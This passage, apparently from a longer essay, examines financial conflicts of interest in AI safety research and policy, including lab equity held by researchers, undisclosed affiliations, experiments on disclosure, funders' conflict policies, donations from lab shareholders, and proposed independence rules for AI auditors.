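Some people outside government give up lab shares although no law requires it. Beth Barnes sold her equity in OpenAI, where she worked before founding METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. She therefore can't lose money on OpenAI shares if METR publishes a damaging report about the company. The sale removed only one possible source of bias, because METR may still need OpenAI's cooperation to test its models, and Barnes may still have friends there.

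Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up his equity when he resigned over concerns about AI safety, two months before any of it would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The article appeared on 9 September, so his first shares would probably have vested shortly before or after Anthropic's listing in November. In an interview, he pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Some people dismiss warnings that AI could end humanity as a way for labs to advertise the power of their products. Giving up his equity makes that motive unlikely in his case, though it doesn't show that his warnings are correct.

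### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for accepting equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made the opposite decision. He left Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. He accepted equity and explained publicly that he could give some of the money away. He also wanted financial security, the freedom to choose or fund his own future work, and the means to help his family. He acknowledged that the conflict was real and said he might give up the equity later.

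One critic replied that someone who evaluates an AI model should not lose a fortune by finding that it is unsafe. An evaluator with $43.9 million of equity, the average per Anthropic employee at the offer price, would lose $4.39 million if her findings delayed a model and the share price fell by 10%.

Donations are a good reason to want the money, but like the analyst's promise to charity, they would leave Carlsmith with a stake in the share price. He might even mind a loss to causes he thought vital more than a loss to himself. Security is a reason for high pay, but that pay could come in cash that does not depend on the share price. The argument from freedom depends on when the shares vest. He can afford to resign in protest once he has sold vested shares, but resigning before they vest would cost him money, as it did Coxon.

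In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who owned equity said he had never noticed it affecting his judgement when he argued for safety measures that would cost the company money. He thought his friends and his secure, high-status job were stronger sources of bias. He may be right about those, but the equity could have biased him without his noticing, and refusing it would still remove one source of bias.

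Another argument for owning shares is that a warning is more credible when it costs the speaker money. This argument applies only to reports of danger. If a shareholder reports that a model is safe, which is the finding a lab relies on when it wants to release a model, her shares give outsiders a reason to doubt her.

Carlsmith's best argument is that if all safety staff followed the critic's advice and refused equity, they would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more powerful, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. A lab could avoid this by paying its safety evaluators the same total in cash. The critic's objection is strongest for those evaluators, because they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. It applies less directly to Carlsmith, who was hired to shape how Claude behaves, although he too may have to recommend changes that would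 cost the company money.

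## Researchers and funders outside government

Section 208 does not apply to think-tank researchers or foundation officers. If the analyst with 2,000 Anthropic shares moved from the government AI office to a private institute, she could write the same memo on the safety rule, publish it and keep her shares. The nearest federal equivalent covers researchers with grants from the National Institutes of Health or the National Science Foundation. Bruton and Sacco explain in *What's It To Me?* that, under those rules, officials at the researchers' own institutions review and manage the conflicts that researchers disclose. An institute that takes no money from either agency writes its own rules, which often require little more than disclosure.

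### Missing company ties

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published by 17 researchers in 2024, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments commit to far-reaching rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article left out. One was vice president of AI research at Meta. The others had co-founded World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale or :probabl, companies that AI rules might affect.

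A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had "unlisted affiliations" and that the views were personal. It did not name the authors or the companies.

Casper and colleagues disagreed with the article, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses, but anyone can check the affiliations. The omission doesn't show that the five slanted the text, which 12 other people also signed. The omission still matters to a legislator deciding how much evidence to demand before she regulates, because companies often gain when she waits.

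### Holden Karnofsky at the Carnegie Endowment

Holden Karnofsky disclosed much more. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, the funder Carlsmith later left for Anthropic, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In April 2024 he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) gave his marriage as one reason for leaving Open Philanthropy. He thought the funder would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its grants. He stayed on its board.

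The Carnegie Endowment's biography of him mentions the marriage and his "financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI via his spouse", who used to work at OpenAI. He also said he often raised the conflict at the start of meetings if he wasn't sure the other person knew.

One critic guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked what he was doing about it. Karnofsky replied that his wife, Anthropic's president, did not plan to sell all her equity in the company. He said that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights that affected the company's governance. He added that he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to her, whether or not she owned shares. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that nearly everything he advocated would, if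 anything, make the shares less valuable.

He was right that selling would not have ended the conflict, but it would have removed a very large financial interest. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). A year later, Forbes estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. If Amodei owned that proportion in January 2025, her stake was worth about $1.1 billion. The term "financial exposure" does not show how large the stake was, because it would apply equally to the analyst's 2,000 shares.

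His claim about the direction of his advice is harder to judge. At Carnegie, Karnofsky (2024) wrote *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper about promises to add specific protections if AI models develop specific dangerous abilities. Anthropic had already made such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* gives as an example of the commitments he was writing about. These commitments could cost a lab money by delaying a model, but they could also save it money if legislators accepted them in place of a stricter law.

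A reader who knew about the author's marriage could watch for that second possibility and look for a critique by someone with no stake in a lab, but could not tell how the paper would have differed without the marriage. A federal official with the same marriage would have needed a waiver to work on a rule for AI labs.

In January 2025, four months after the paper came out, Karnofsky joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes that, because of his wife's stake, people could not see him as independent no matter where he worked.

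### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure works if readers discount biased advice by about the right amount and the adviser doesn't make the advice worse in response. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested both conditions with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in full.

The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, but others earned up to $5.50 when it was too high. The jars held $18.16 on average.

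| | Adviser paid for accurate guesses | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average advice by $4. Estimators became warier, but the gap between the advice and their guesses grew by only $2.47. The average guess of $18.14 looks almost perfect because guesses that were far too high cancelled out others that were far too low.

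Cain gives two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosure. They may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls moral licensing. Or they may expect the estimator to discount their figure, and so raise it to compensate.

The evidence that estimators earned less is weaker than the evidence that the advice got worse, because the fall in their earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated local house prices, a subject they could judge better. Advisers again inflated their advice more when they had to disclose the conflict. A later repeat of that experiment confirmed the effect on advisers but found little effect on the estimates.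 In the two house-price experiments combined, estimators still earned less when the conflict was disclosed.

None of the advisers discussed so far could refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose between being paid for high guesses by the estimators they advised and being paid for accurate ones. When the choice stayed secret, 63% chose the scheme that created a conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, 35% of estimators guessed accurately, compared with 14% without it. A disclosure rule might likewise persuade a researcher to turn down a consulting fee from an AI lab, but it can do less about a spouse's job or shares that the researcher can't yet sell.

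The effect of disclosure also depends on the setting. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can reduce bias where advisers believe clients come first, and increase it where they believe self-interest comes first. Other researchers found that disclosure helped when advisers had a reputation to protect or faced penalties. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments supporting disclosure made lies unrealistically easy to identify. In their view, the harder problem is an adviser who sincerely believes her own biased advice.

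AI policy looks more like that harder problem, because nobody can check what a licensing rule would have achieved. But unlike the students, who were anonymous, policy researchers sign their work, and their opponents read it.

Even expert readers may not adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial with 838 reviewers at a medical journal, about half of whom were shown the authors' disclosures. Papers with conflicts averaged 2.96 out of 5 from reviewers who saw the disclosures and 2.85 from those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the papers may have deserved no penalty, but the reviewers had said they could correct for conflicts, and there was no sign that they did.

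### Coefficient Giving's policy

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff decide which AI safety groups get money, and many have friends or former colleagues at those groups. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* sets out what they must do:

1. Each person who investigates grants keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and updates it at least once a year. It covers family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and anyone who supports her financially.
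2. The legal team reviews the list and recommends a remedy. In mild cases she tells the other people who approve the grant. In more serious ones an independent reviewer assesses it, or she recuses herself.
3. At the start of each investigation or renewal, she makes sure that her manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

Unlike the federal conflict statute, the policy covers friends and mentors. Staff need approval before they accept outside pay and must disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse. The organisation also discourages them from joining the boards of groups it funds.

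Its rule on investments is narrower. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade any shares on confidential information. A trading ban doesn't stop staff from owning shares, and the public summary of the policy doesn't mention any duty to divest. If Anthropic is on the list, an employee who arrived with 2,000 shares might be unable to sell them without special permission.

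The policy also does not promise to publish anyone's list. A critic of Karnofsky noted that Open Philanthropy had generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in 2017. The public therefore has to trust that a grant officer's colleagues, who can consider the conflict, did so.

### Donations from lab shareholders

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued those pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had given away in its history. If the founders' combined stake is now worth $200 billion, as Gerut reported, 80% of it is $160 billion. Many other employees have promised at least 10% of their income. Some of the pledged money will probably go to groups that judge Anthropic's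 safety.

A pledge leaves the donor with a stake in the share price, and it can give the recipient one too. Suppose a group that tests AI models expects $4 million of its $10 million budget to come from shares donated by Anthropic staff. If the group publishes a damaging report and the price falls by 10%, the same number of shares will bring in $400,000 less. If the donors are offended and stop giving, the group will lose the whole $4 million.

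Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to do the reviews.

Donors can shape the field just by funding work they agree with. An Anthropic employee is more likely to support a group that tests models than one that wants to halt their development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A funder may also turn down a group because it thinks the group's plans are poor, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applied.

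METR, the evaluator that Barnes founded, has one of the stricter funding rules. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter. By November, its website said that it could not accept donations "made by or at the direction of" any employee of a frontier AI company. That statement does not mention former employees, who may own just as many shares. METR also accepts free use of the labs' models, which it needs for its tests, and says that its reports on companies disclose any conflicts it can't remove.

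Other groups' policies varied widely in March, according to Transformer:

- Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepted money from large labs.
- The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from lab employees.
- The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refused money from companies that develop frontier AI and, for the time being, from their employees.

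Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article itself discloses.

Money can also pass through an intermediary. METR receives grants from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which Transformer expects to attract donations from Anthropic staff. If an employee gives to such a fund and lets its managers choose the recipients, she has arguably not directed the money to METR.

### Dustin Moskovitz and the Biden White House

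Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is Coefficient Giving's biggest funder and was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from the shares himself, but the charity still gains when their price rises. A grant officer who depends on the charity's money could therefore shrink her future budget by funding an effective campaign against Anthropic.

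The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced his money further. Between 2019 and 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $97 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and supplied almost all of its funding. Jason Matheny, its founding director, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and recruited Ben Buchanan from the think tank to work on AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those limits.

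In 2024 Republican Senator Ted Cruz wrote that arrangements like this raised reasonable concerns that AI staff were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The article includes the caveat that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

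The documents show a funding link, but they do not show that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced the chip policy. Open Philanthropy began funding the think tank about two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Section 208 would not normally apply to such an indirect link, because it does not cover the interests of an employer's donors.

### Whether to take the money

The main argument for accepting donations from lab shareholders is that AI safety groups have few other sources of funding. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it supplies a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. A group that gets most of its budget from Coefficient might become more independent by adding donors from Anthropic. Lab employees also know the technology well enough to spot a weak proposal. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and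 critic of effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" if lab employees used their money to improve their own industry.

Wenar also warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks. A group that relies on donations from Anthropic's shareholders may find it harder to conclude that Anthropic should be restrained, even if its donors have never complained. The group's opponents can also dismiss it as a lobby for those shareholders, however good its work. Donors from Anthropic may not correct many of Coefficient's blind spots, since they often share a social circle with its staff.

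Another critic has proposed a way to test these fears. If they are justified, he would expect money from Anthropic shares to make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI to grow more slowly than other groups. Together, these results would show which opinions had become easier to fund, though neither would prove that donors had influenced anyone's opinion.

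Whether a group should take the money probably depends on what it does. Donors matter less when a group publishes a training method that other researchers can test. A group that decides whether a lab's model is safe, using evidence outsiders cannot see, has good reason to refuse the money. METR can refuse it partly because its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute.

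### Independence rules for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for outside experts who would use a lab's confidential information to check its safety claims. Many of its co-authors work for organisations, including METR, that might carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The co-authors include Casper and Rishi Bommasani, who was the lead author of the article whose missing affiliations Casper had criticised.

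The proposed rules would bar a lead auditor from owning shares directly in the lab she audits. She would have to disclose indirect interests, and everyone else on the audit would have to disclose any shares they own. Public registers could list auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The auditor's fee could not depend on the findings, and the firm would have to keep its auditing separate from any consulting.

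They also want cooling-off periods in both directions. Someone who leaves a lab would have to wait before auditing it, which would give her time to sell her shares and let old loyalties fade. An auditor would have to wait before taking a job at a lab she had audited. This would give her less reason to please a future employer, a motive that a register of shareholdings would not reveal.

The ban on shares covers only lead auditors because so many AI experts own equity that a wider ban might leave too few people to do the work. For the same reason, someone who has recently left a lab could join an audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. This is a sensible compromise, but a narrow task can decide the result, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A subcontractor with shares might also do most of the work that a lead auditor puts her name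 to. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, because this has improved results in financial auditing.

The small number of labs also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other industries, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. An audit firm whose only clients were four labs paying equal fees would get 25% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven such clients to bring each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues say that AI may need a higher limit, and they call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors without making them dependent on the labs they audit.
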